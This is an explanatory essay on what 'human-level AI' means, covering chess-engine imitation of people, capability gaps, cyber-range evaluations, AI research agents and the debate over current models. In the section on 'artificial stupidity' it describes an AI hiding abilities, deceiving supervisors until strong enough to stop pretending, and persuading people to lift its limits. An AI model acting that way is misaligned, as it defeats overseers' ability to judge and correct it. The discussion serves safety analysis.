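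They compared a machine that hides its inhuman talents to an aeroplane with a beak and feathers glued on. Inventors really did put beaks and flapping wings on their flying machines, and around 1900 somebody patented a flying suit covered with feathers. Copying as many features of birds as possible made sense at the time, because birds were the only working example of flight and nobody knew which features mattered.

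Progress in flight became much faster when engineers stopped copying birds. The Wright brothers solved lift, stability, steering and the ratio of power to weight as separate problems, one at a time. Engineers discovered the aerofoil, the wing shape that produces lift, through experiments with artificial flyers. Only then could people recognise it in a gull's wing, which is too complicated to have suggested the idea. The laws of aerodynamics apply to any wing, and Ford (2019) thinks the laws of thought likewise apply to any reasoner.

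The roboticist Rodney Brooks accepts that a human-level intelligence may not need to work much like a human one, but he thinks the usual comparison with aircraft, which fly without copying birds, makes aircraft look better than they are. We still can't fly up from the ground and perch in a tall tree, and we need large, noisy machines to take off and land wherever we like. He suggests that aircraft might benefit from being a little more like birds.

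But Brooks wants aircraft to perch, which is another of a bird's abilities. Nobody wants them to have a bird's limits, such as being unable to carry 300 passengers, so his reply gives us no reason to copy weaknesses.

The goal of human-level AI does conflict with another part of Hayes and Ford's position. They were happy for aircraft never to perch as birds do, and they looked forward to "useful idiot savants" that could mow lawns or prepare tax returns but do nothing else. We can want a machine with the whole range of human abilities and still accept their argument against copying human weaknesses.

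Hayes and Ford expected that a machine assembled from AI techniques would be superhuman in some ways and "curiously inept in others", much like the "strange intelligence" that Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict. Making it pass for human would require fixing its weaknesses, which would make it more capable, and hiding its superhuman abilities, which would not.

### A weakened chess engine doesn't play like a person

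Imitating people might be easy if we started with a superhuman system and made it worse. Chess is a good test of this idea, because engines are far stronger than any person and websites have recorded hundreds of millions of human games by players of every skill level.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested whether weakened chess engines choose the same moves as people. The usual way to weaken an engine is to limit how many moves ahead it can look. The paper used 15 versions of Stockfish, a leading engine, each with a different limit, to try to predict the moves people had played on the website Lichess.

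They used nine sets of 10,000 games each, by players rated from about 1100 to 1900. The average rating on the site was 1525, so this covers much of the ordinary range. They removed the opening moves, which many players memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left, leaving about 500,000 positions in each set.

Among versions of the chess engine Stockfish, the strongest were the best at predicting human moves at almost every level of skill. Weakening the engine did not make it more like a weak player. Even for predicting a fairly weak player's moves, the best choice is the strongest version available, although it plays far better than that player.

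A strong chess engine can match weak players' moves more often than a weakened engine does. *Maia-2* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, points out that people generally try to avoid mistakes, so good moves are easier to predict than bad ones. Suppose that 40% of weak players find the best move in some position, and the rest split evenly among six worse moves. A strong engine that picks the best move will match 40% of them. A weakened engine that picks one of the worse moves will match only 10%, since even the players who make a mistake will mostly make a different one.

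McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tested Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself, and made weaker versions by stopping its training early. Chess commentators had said that engines of this type played in a more human style. Leela matched human moves more often than the limited versions of Stockfish did. But each version of Leela predicted weak and strong players' moves about equally well, so none of them captured how people play at a particular level.

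Training a similar neural network on human games gave much better results. This system, Maia, learned to predict the move a person would make, and it didn't search ahead. Each of its nine versions learned from games in a different range of ratings and was most accurate for players near that level.

Later systems have improved on Maia. The original versions are less accurate for players outside their rating range, or when one player is much stronger than the other. *Maia-2* uses a single model that takes both players' ratings into account, and it is more accurate than the 1100 and 1900 versions of Maia for almost all combinations of ratings. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) claims a 25% improvement over Maia.

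A developer who wants a machine to make human mistakes therefore has to teach it those mistakes, usually from many examples. Language models may need less extra training for this because they already learn from huge amounts of human writing. That probably explains why a short prompt was enough to make GPT-4.5 sound like a young person on the internet, whereas no amount of weakening made Stockfish play like a beginner.

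### Weaknesses that nobody designed

A machine may still acquire human weaknesses, even if its developer has no reason to add them.

*Could a digital intelligence be bad at math?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions the common assumption that an AI will be good at whatever computers are good at. An amateur can build a simple calculator in a weekend, yet people spend years learning arithmetic and still make mistakes. The post suggests that people struggle because they learn arithmetic with abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as recognising shapes and remembering words. A machine that learned arithmetic after other skills might end up with an equally roundabout method.

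One commenter added that recurrent neural networks, an older kind of learning system, were notoriously bad at adding numbers. Language models have had similar trouble. GPT-4 could write fluent essays but earned only four of the ten points for mathematics in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework. The chips it ran on do billions of sums per second, but this didn't make the model good at mathematics.

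A *brain emulation* would have human weaknesses for a different reason. This is a hypothetical program that copies a particular person's brain in enough detail to think as that person does. If the person couldn't multiply 47 by 86 in her head, the emulation couldn't either. It would be a replica, at least at first, and it might well count as human-level AI. But like the inventors who put beaks on flying machines, its developers would have copied the weakness only because they didn't know which parts they could leave out.

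Such weaknesses may not last long. Several commenters on the LessWrong post say that a machine with poor arithmetic could just use a calculator program. Others reply that people can use calculators too, so this gives the machine no special advantage. Both sides are right, and it is hard to see why anyone would keep a machine as bad at arithmetic as an unaided person, since that would mean withholding a calculator, which any schoolchild can use.

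A calculator is an especially good remedy because arithmetic is easy to separate from other tasks. The machine only has to recognise when it needs a calculation, enter the right numbers and interpret the result. No comparable tool supplies good judgement, and external notes are at best a partial substitute for memory. Some unintended weaknesses could therefore persist for years, but they would be problems for developers to solve, not requirements for human-level AI.

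### When human limits are useful

Human limits can help when the task is to behave as people do, because reproducing those limits is then part of the task.

Before printing a new form, a tax office could test it on simulated taxpayers to find out which questions will confuse people, but the test would be useless if the simulated taxpayers understood every question. For the same reason, a psychologist's model of human memory should forget the things that people forget. A model that remembers everything may be an impressive machine, but it is a bad model of human memory.

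Hayes and Ford doubt that building a replica is a sensible approach, even when the main aim is to understand human intelligence. They would rather look for principles that apply to minds in general, as aerodynamics applies to both gulls and aeroplanes. This is good advice about replicas of a whole person, but a theory of human forgetting still has to account for what people forget.

Teaching is another good use, because a chess tutor who knows which mistakes a student is likely to make can set suitable exercises. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg therefore trained a second network to predict when a player was about to make a serious mistake, and its predictions were much better than those of the simpler methods they compared it with. But a system that only imitates a weak player can't identify which moves are bad, so the tutor also needs a strong engine such as Stockfish, which McIlroy-Young and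 Kleinberg had to use to measure the mistakes.

Opponents in video games also have deliberate limits, though these often have little to do with imitating people. The game designer Lars Liden, whom Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite, recommends that computer-controlled enemies miss with their first shot so that the player knows where the attack is coming from. In a fight with dozens of enemies, he suggests that only two should really attack at a time. Real soldiers don't behave like this, but the limits are meant to make the game fun.

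In each of these cases, somebody wants a particular limit for a specific purpose, and a more capable system could in principle provide it on request. An actor who can read can still play a man who can't. Imitating human mistakes may even belong on a long list of human skills, since good teachers and novelists do it, but the machine doesn't have to make those mistakes the rest of the time.

### Would human limits make AI safer?

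Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose keeping an AGI at or below the ability of an average person, partly by restricting its hardware and partly by giving it human biases. They worry that without limits, an AGI could become superintelligent and people could lose control of it.

They base their hardware limits on estimates of what the brain can do. The machine's working memory would hold only two or three items at a time, since people can keep only about seven in mind. It would pause before responding to an image, because the brain takes up to a tenth of a second to process a complex one. They also consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because the machine could hold a compressed copy of the English Wikipedia, which takes up about 12 gigabytes.

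Limiting what a machine can do is a sensible idea, because we don't have to rely on it to behave well if it can't do the harmful thing. But the specific limits have serious problems.

The storage limit is the easiest to check. Trazzi and Yampolskiy say that Turing considered 10 million bits, a little over one megabyte, a practical amount for passing his test. But in the passage they quote, he says only that a memory of this size was feasible with 1950 technology. He estimated that the test might require up to a hundred times as much. Even that looks far too low for current methods. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which did about as well as people in Jones and Bergen's test, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, or *parameters*. At one byte each, they would take up about 40 times the proposed maximum. It's also unclear why a copy of Wikipedia should make a machine superintelligent, since most people can read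 it on their phones.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that limiting the number of operations per second isn't enough. Nothing in evolution required the brain's methods to be as efficient as possible, so a better-designed machine could be much more capable with the same resources. Developers would then have to limit its methods too, which is much harder than reducing its storage.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy list 14 biases that might make an AGI safer. These are even less reliable, because a bias that helps in one situation can easily do harm in another.

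| Human bias | The hoped-for benefit | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy: underestimating how long plans will take | the AI can't successfully plan a takeover | it tries anyway and does damage, and it also plans ordinary work badly |
| Confirmation bias: favouring evidence for what one already believes | it keeps finding reasons to help people | it clings just as firmly to a harmful belief |
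| Conservatism: being slow to revise one's views | it keeps its original good values | it keeps bad values if the training went wrong |
| Authority bias: giving too much weight to authority | it prefers conventional values | it obeys anyone who sounds important |
| Spotlight effect: overestimating how much others notice | it behaves as if someone is watching | it finds out that nobody is |

Several of these benefits appear only if the AI already has good values or correct beliefs, and giving it those is the hard part of making it safe. People have all of these biases, and some have still planned coups. Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn that some of the biases can cause irrational behaviour and that developers should add them cautiously. Their shorter version of the proposal, *Artificial Stupidity* (2020), omits the list of biases and focuses on hardware.

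A more basic problem is that "artificial stupidity" covers both a machine that lacks an ability and one that hides it. Turing's machine, for example, can still add correctly. The difference doesn't matter in a party game, but it matters a great deal for safety, because a hidden ability can still be used to cause harm. Training a machine to seem less capable than it is might also teach it to deceive its supervisors. Trazzi and Yampolskiy discuss this danger when they describe an AI that behaves well under observation until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Their limits would be useful only if the machine really lacked the restricted abilities.

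The limits would also have to stay in place, which means the machine must not rewrite its own code, upgrade its hardware or buy computing power online. A machine might not need superhuman powers of manipulation to talk people into removing its limits, since ordinary con artists persuade people to do foolish things every day. Trazzi and Yampolskiy disagree, and think that an AGI of human intelligence wouldn't be persuasive enough without such powers.

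Even real and permanent limits would have drawbacks. A machine that can keep only three things in mind would make a poor assistant to an engineer or a doctor, and customers would prefer one without that limit. As a commenter on the LessWrong post says about arithmetic, if one developer makes an AGI with a flaw and publishes the method, another developer can make a version without it. The proposal would therefore work only if nearly all developers accepted the same limits, including those who would profit most from ignoring them.

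Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge several other weaknesses. Their design assumes that the first AGI will imitate the brain with neural networks. They say that a ban on self-modification might conflict with making the machine easy to correct, that a machine under such heavy constraints might not be generally intelligent, and that the approach can't produce a safe superintelligence.

Safety concerns don't give a good reason to match a machine's limits to those of people. A human-level talent for fraud is more dangerous than superhuman multiplication, especially in a machine that can talk to thousands of people at once. A developer worried about fraud should restrict the machine's access to bank accounts and have somebody check its messages. Making it worse at arithmetic would not help. Banks have dealt with dishonest clerks in a similar way, by requiring a second signature on large payments.

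## Why a roughly human-level system would exceed humans in places

If nobody limits a machine's abilities to the human level, some will pass that level long before others reach it. AI Impacts concludes that the first machine to match people at everything may therefore look "very super-human" instead of human-level.

### The last ability to arrive

Suppose a machine counts as human-level only when it is at least as good as a person at every mental skill. It will reach human level at some skills before others, and those early skills will probably keep improving while the rest catch up. So when the machine first qualifies, it will be about as good as a person at its weakest skill and much better at many others.

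Chess and Go show how this can happen. Programs overtook the best human players at chess in 2006 but at Go only in 2017, so a machine that had to match the best people at both couldn't have appeared before 2017. By then, chess programs had improved for another eleven years. The best ones now have ratings of about 3700, about 800 points above the human record. Under the Elo system, a player 800 points weaker should score about one point in a hundred games. The exact gap is uncertain because programs mostly play each other, but such a machine would be well above human level at chess.

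We can put the argument as a formula. Suppose a skill reaches parity *g* months before the last one does, and afterwards doubles every *d* months. When the machine qualifies, that skill will be at

2^(g/d) times the human level.

A skill that doubles every year will be at four times the human level two years after reaching it. Doubling only makes literal sense for things we can count, such as sums per minute, but the same reasoning applies loosely to other skills.

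The argument depends on abilities reaching human level at different times. If they all reached it together, *g* would be zero and the machine would match a person in every ability. Krakauer's finding that AI models' scores rise and fall together doesn't make that likely, because two abilities can improve together and still reach human level years apart.

The argument also depends on abilities continuing to improve after they reach human level. Developers could prevent this by capping abilities for safety, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed. Some skills also have a natural ceiling. Most people can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it better. And a system that only imitates people might level off near their level, although one that learns from its own results, as Leela does at chess, needn't stop there. If only some skills level off, the system will still be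 superhuman at the rest.

The conclusion is weaker if "human-level" means roughly as good as people overall. We can't call such a machine superhuman at everything, because it may still be worse than people at several things. But if its simple average equals the human baseline and any of its scores is below the baseline, another must be above it. The four-task system already scored ten times the baseline in arithmetic while still falling short at new games.

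AI Impacts prefers the strict standard but warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any system technically meets it. For example, if an office job needs eight of ten mental skills, a machine with those eight could do the job, however bad it was at the other two.

### Speed, copies and price

A machine could do things no person can, even if none of its skills were better than a person's, because it can be copied. A hospital that needs a hundred more radiologists has to wait years for them to train. Once one machine can do the work, the hospital only needs enough computers to run a hundred copies. If a thousand copies of a programmer could divide a job perfectly, they would do in one day what takes one programmer about four years. Most jobs don't divide so neatly, though. Copies of the same system also tend to make the same mistakes, so asking a thousand of them for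 advice helps less than asking a thousand people.

Making many attempts at low cost helps most when the results are easy to check. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, gave AI models and nine human experts the same piece of code to speed up. Two early models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each found a solution that beat all nine experts. METR noted that generating text costs very little compared with human labour, but also that its tasks had clearer goals and quicker feedback than real research.

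Machines can also cost much more than people, as OpenAI's o3 did on the ARC puzzles. In December 2024, a preview version attempted ARC-AGI-1, the oldest set, in two settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the results and puts the price of having a person solve a puzzle at about $5.

| Attempts at each puzzle | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle | Time per puzzle |
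|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

With 1,024 attempts, o3 therefore cost about 900 times as much as a person. Other figures include ARC Prize's first estimate of about $3,000 a puzzle and its later estimate of about $30,000, which Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think*. The amount of computing hadn't changed, but OpenAI later released a different version of o3, so ARC Prize had to price the preview as if it were another model, first o1-pro and later o3-pro.

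On any of these figures, o3 in its expensive setting was at best human-level if cost is ignored, and nowhere near human-level for what it would cost to hire a person. ARC Prize expected the price to become competitive fairly soon. It still didn't consider o3 an AGI, because the model failed some very easy puzzles.

The length of the expensive stage is hard to estimate in general. When AI Impacts discussed this, few AI applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a person, which suggested the stage would be short. But AI Impacts noted that some applications cost far more, and that an early human-level system might also be much slower than a person.

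For some dangers the price hardly matters, since a thief might only need one expensive break-in to succeed.

### A scale for one ability at a time

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, a system's ability at one thing often matters more than its overall ability. One scale from this field compares a machine separately in each domain with the people who build or run it. Most of the scale's examples come from chess.

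| Step | How the machine compares | Example | Why it matters for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | can do nothing its operators can't | chess in 1966, against a master | none of its tactics should surprise them |
| Infrahuman | clearly weaker, with some surprising moves | chess in 1986, against a master | a tactic may surprise them, but the overall result shouldn't |
| Par-human | wins some contests and loses others | a home chess computer in 1991, against a strong amateur | they can't count on winning, or on a barrier that only takes human skill to get past |
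| High-human | as good as exceptional people | chess just before 1996 | it will probably see any strategy that a person sees |
| Superhuman | always wins | chess in 2006 | it may do things that people thought impossible |
| Efficient | human advice no longer helps it | chess around 2016 | they should assume it sees every opportunity that a person sees |
| Strongly superhuman | better by orders of magnitude, or in ways people can't follow | first signs in Go in 2017 | it may win from a much worse position, or act before people can react |
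| Optimal | nothing could do better | draughts in 2007 | no particular danger starts here, but it marks the limit of what is possible |

Machines needn't go through these steps in order. Perfect play at noughts and crosses is optimal but not superhuman. Go programs that could beat the best human players had a weakness that let intermediate players beat them, so they were superhuman in ordinary games but not efficient.

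A single system can also be at a different level in each domain, so a bank could learn very little from an average across domains about whether its security will hold. The bank needs to know how good the system is at breaking into computers and deceiving staff.

### Is "human-level" the wrong threshold?

Some people who worry about AI risk argue that "human-level" is usually the wrong threshold to watch. They think it is a proxy for more important thresholds, such as when AI could greatly speed up AI research, seize power or transform the economy. The proxy becomes less useful as AI gets closer to these thresholds, because we then need to know exactly which abilities each one requires.

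AI often achieves results without the abilities people use to achieve them. The first chess program to beat the world champion probably had worse intuition than he did, but it could examine far more positions. So a machine's lack of some human ability should reassure us only if the machine would need that ability to be dangerous.

If AI could do 80% of jobs, society would change enormously even if it could not do the other 20%. Researchers choose carefully which ideas to pursue because they have time for only a few. A machine that is bad at choosing might make up for it by trying them all.

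Matching a human also isn't always enough. If a new AI system were exactly as good, as fast and as expensive as one human scientist, it would speed up science about as much as hiring one more scientist. Any dramatic effect would have to come from ways it was better than a person, such as being cheap to copy. Being as clever as a person may also have little to do with whether a machine deserves moral consideration, since most people think animals deserve some, and animals would fail nearly all the tests used for AI.

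A developer deciding when to add safeguards needs something more specific than "human-level AI", though the phrase may still be reasonable shorthand for a newspaper headline.

OpenAI has already used a threshold for a single ability, which did not require deciding whether the model was human-level. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as dangerous enough in cyberattacks to need additional safeguards before release. One safeguard was training the model to refuse when users try to trick it into helping with attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of such requests in the company's tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

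### A network attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It couldn't finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", representing an industrial network, but a newer version finished that range within about a month, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By December, two OpenAI models had finished a harder range, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve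 Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026).

| Range | Model | Runs that finished the range |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
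| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the median cost of a successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A security consultant would probably charge $168 for an hour or two of work.

These results don't prove that the models could take over a well-defended company. The first two ranges had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. In every range the model began inside the network. A setup error in Zero Energy gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that ordinary users face.

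These results don't prove that the models are better than human experts. The 20 hours is only AISI's estimate, and AISI doesn't give a human success rate to compare with the 6 out of 10. The results are better evidence that a dangerous ability can develop quickly even if other abilities don't. AISI also found that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard.

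In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend. If an ability doubled every 4.7 months and reached parity two years before the last ability did, it would be at about 34 times the human level by the time the system was human-level at everything. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but at this rate even a short gap between the two would make a large difference.

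### Research that needs more than engineering

AI research is the other ability that people often treat as a danger threshold, because AI that improved AI could speed up everything else. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call a shadow evaluation. They took a central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An AI agent, a model that can use a computer and work for long periods by itself, tried to answer each question in a paper of its own. The researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

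One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional money for experiments. It could search the web but couldn't look up the human authors' findings, which were unpublished.

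The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier work, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People only patched a bug in the surrounding software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

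But the human authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents had started with good ideas, some of which resembled the humans' own early ideas. The agents then abandoned the most ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

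The agents also made little use of their advantages. An agent can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, yet both stopped with more than half of their model budget unused. AI reviewers kept telling them the drafts weren't good enough, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of trying another approach.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. The agent found a more realistic dataset, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

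Two research questions are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the core researchers were already known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is imminent, and they say this could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study. The researchers also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. Still, the scores weren't close to acceptance, and more recent evidence points the same way. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which recent models tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a human paper they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains.

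An experiment from August to November 2026 came close to testing whether a large number of agents could make up for poor taste by trying everything. Nearly a thousand agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in 12 weeks, according to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with similar human papers, without being told which were which.

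| Criterion (out of 10) | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Conclusions supported by the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

This profile is uneven even within one profession. We should be careful with the scores, since AI judges may favour the way AI writes. The agents also often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests. People had set the general directions, and because copying the agents produced a great many papers, people also had more to go through to find the ones that deserved attention.

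### When one missing ability holds back the rest

Sceptics can take this as evidence that superhuman abilities don't matter much until a system also has the abilities it lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison of a mind with an engine supports the same view. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the researchers behind the shadow evaluations put the agents' lack of judgement first among their findings. The agents' engineering was good enough, but it couldn't make up for a badly chosen experiment.

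Suppose AI does 90% of the work in a research project a thousand times faster than people, while people do the other 10% at their usual speed. A project that used to take 100 days would still take a little over 10, so it would be only about ten times faster. Making the AI a million times faster than people would save about two more hours. To go much faster, the researchers would have to automate the remaining 10%.

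This is a good argument against assuming that a machine with some superhuman abilities can do anything, but it is less reassuring about particular dangers. Research ten times as fast would still be a huge change, and some dangerous tasks may not need the missing ability. It is easier to check whether a model has taken over a simulated network than whether it has judged correctly that a research idea is worth a month of work. Weak research judgement didn't stop models from finishing AISI's ranges, though we don't know whether those models would have failed as researchers in the same way.

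The sceptics' argument is also compatible with AI Impacts' argument. While one ability is missing, it may limit how useful all the others are. But the longer it takes to arrive, the more the others can improve, and a system that acquires it could quickly become much more useful or dangerous. The change would be less sudden if the missing ability improved gradually. Kirgis and colleagues saw some sign of gradual improvement, since their agents wrote worse papers in trial runs without extended reasoning.

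Nobody can yet measure this well enough to say which is more likely. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is too weak to forecast the automation of AI research. It also warns that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

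## Whether current systems qualify

In 2026, several prominent researchers and executives said that AI had reached human level, while others looked at much the same test results and said it hadn't. Some disagreed about what the term means, and some about how much the results prove. A third group thought no result could settle the matter unless we also knew how the machine produced it.

### The case for current language models

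In February 2026, *Nature* published a short essay arguing that language models are already generally intelligent. It was by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests) and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy.

According to Johnson, the argument begins with four things that general intelligence doesn't require. A system needn't be perfect, because human experts make mistakes even in their own fields. It needn't master every task, because nobody does, and a heart surgeon who can't understand a contract is still generally intelligent. It also needn't work the way a human brain does or be superintelligent. All four points fit the idea of human-level AI as rough general competence.

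They say general intelligence requires ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within them. They sort the evidence for it into three tiers.

| Tier | Evidence | Do leading models meet it, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test | basic literacy and adequate conversation | yes |
| Expert | gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | yes |
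| Superhuman | revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | not needed, since few people meet it |

They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site. This is true, since we don't expect people to win olympiad medals before we call them generally intelligent. But it doesn't show that we are being unfair to machines, for the reason McCarthy gave with his example of repeating digits. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly argues in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that a machine that gets a good score on an exam may not be able to do what a person with the same score could do.

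The tiers are also easier to meet than the essay's starting definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Olympiad problems and conversation are only a sample of those tasks. A model could do very well on them and still fail to remember people it met the day before, as GPT-5 did in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework.

### Test scores and flexibility

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that the essay confuses success on benchmarks with intelligence. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence that holds up in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues reach their conclusion by weakening that definition.

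That disagreement is about the definition. They take Legg and Hutter's 2007 account as a standard and treat definitions based on economically useful work as later departures from it. But Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005, although he called the goal human-level AI. McCarthy would have agreed with them about flexibility, but the field has had several definitions from early on, so it's hard to accuse anyone of abandoning the original one.

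Their other, more serious complaint is about the evidence. Developers have strong financial reasons to train models on material that resembles the tests. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unreliable after small changes to the test conditions. If a model can get a diagnosis right without the key information, its score is weak evidence of how it would treat a real patient.

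They also describe a study in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, while the models gave confident answers even when the material was marked as uncertain. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this to show that the underlying processes differ. That may be so, but the difference was also visible in the answers, so a test that scored confidence as well as correctness would have detected it.

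Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (roughly, how much an economy produces from the same labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But this is a forecast from 2025, and companies often take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, so productivity could grow slowly even if AI systems were generally intelligent.

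GPT-6 Astra's success with the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 partly answers the complaint that current systems handle novelty poorly. It doesn't show that they are reliable, because those games have fixed rules and a model can usually tell when it has won.

### Goals and bodies

Some philosophers who commented on Daily Nous thought the essay had dismissed objections too quickly. Chen and colleagues accept that models normally act only when a user gives them a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which people would call intelligent if it always answered correctly, even though it never started a conversation. Will Conner wanted much more argument than this comparison, and suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when its situation changes and pursue them adaptively.

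The two sides agree on most of the facts here but disagree about the definition. If "human-level" means rough competence at human tasks, goals matter to the extent that the tasks require them. A shop manager who notices that the freezer is failing and calls an engineer is doing part of her job, and a system that never did such things would lack a common and useful human skill. Whether the goal was the system's own is a separate question from whether it can do the job.

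There is a similar dispute about whether intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues point out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Conner replies that Hawking still had a body, and that people who think bodies matter are usually concerned with feedback from one's surroundings. Another commenter, Daniel Story, notes that the essay defines AGI by what humans can do, but then calls it human-centred bias to include tasks that require movement.

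Story is right that the essay can't easily hold both positions. It could say that movement isn't "cognitive", but then somebody has to decide whether driving is, since it takes judgement as well as movement. Mitchell gives a less flattering explanation of why definitions of AGI left out physical abilities. By her account in Scientific American, common definitions dropped them once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean the ability to do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

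Machines are also getting better at physical tasks, at least in simulation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in November 2026 on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Controlling a simulated robot is still far from being able to do a real task in an unfamiliar place, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

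### Can outputs settle the question?

Chen and colleagues argue that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on Daily Nous that this approach fails in principle. A machine that looked up its replies in an enormous table, which listed a sensible reply to every possible typed conversation, could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent.

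Such a table could never exist. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible messages of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the visible universe. Most are gibberish, but the number of sensible ones also becomes unmanageable as a conversation gets longer. Maudlin accepts that the table is impractical but says this doesn't matter, because his point is about the concept of intelligence. He adds that language models prove an unintelligent system with good outputs can be much smaller. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what the argument is about.

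His better point is that we should use everything we know. A shopper can usually recognise an apple at a glance, but if she knew that people had spent years making convincing fake fruit, she would be right to look more carefully.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we don't fully understand how human minds work and have no explanation for clever human behaviour other than intelligence, whereas we can explain a language model's behaviour by the fact that engineers built it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Vannacci would accept a machine as generally intelligent only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour.

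No computer program could pass this test, because whatever a program does follows from its computations. People might fail it too if neuroscientists fully explained the brain, but it would be odd to conclude then that nobody had been intelligent. Saying that a model predicts the next token explains very little about how it solves a particular geometry problem. As Leon Bergen told Johnson, researchers have no detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

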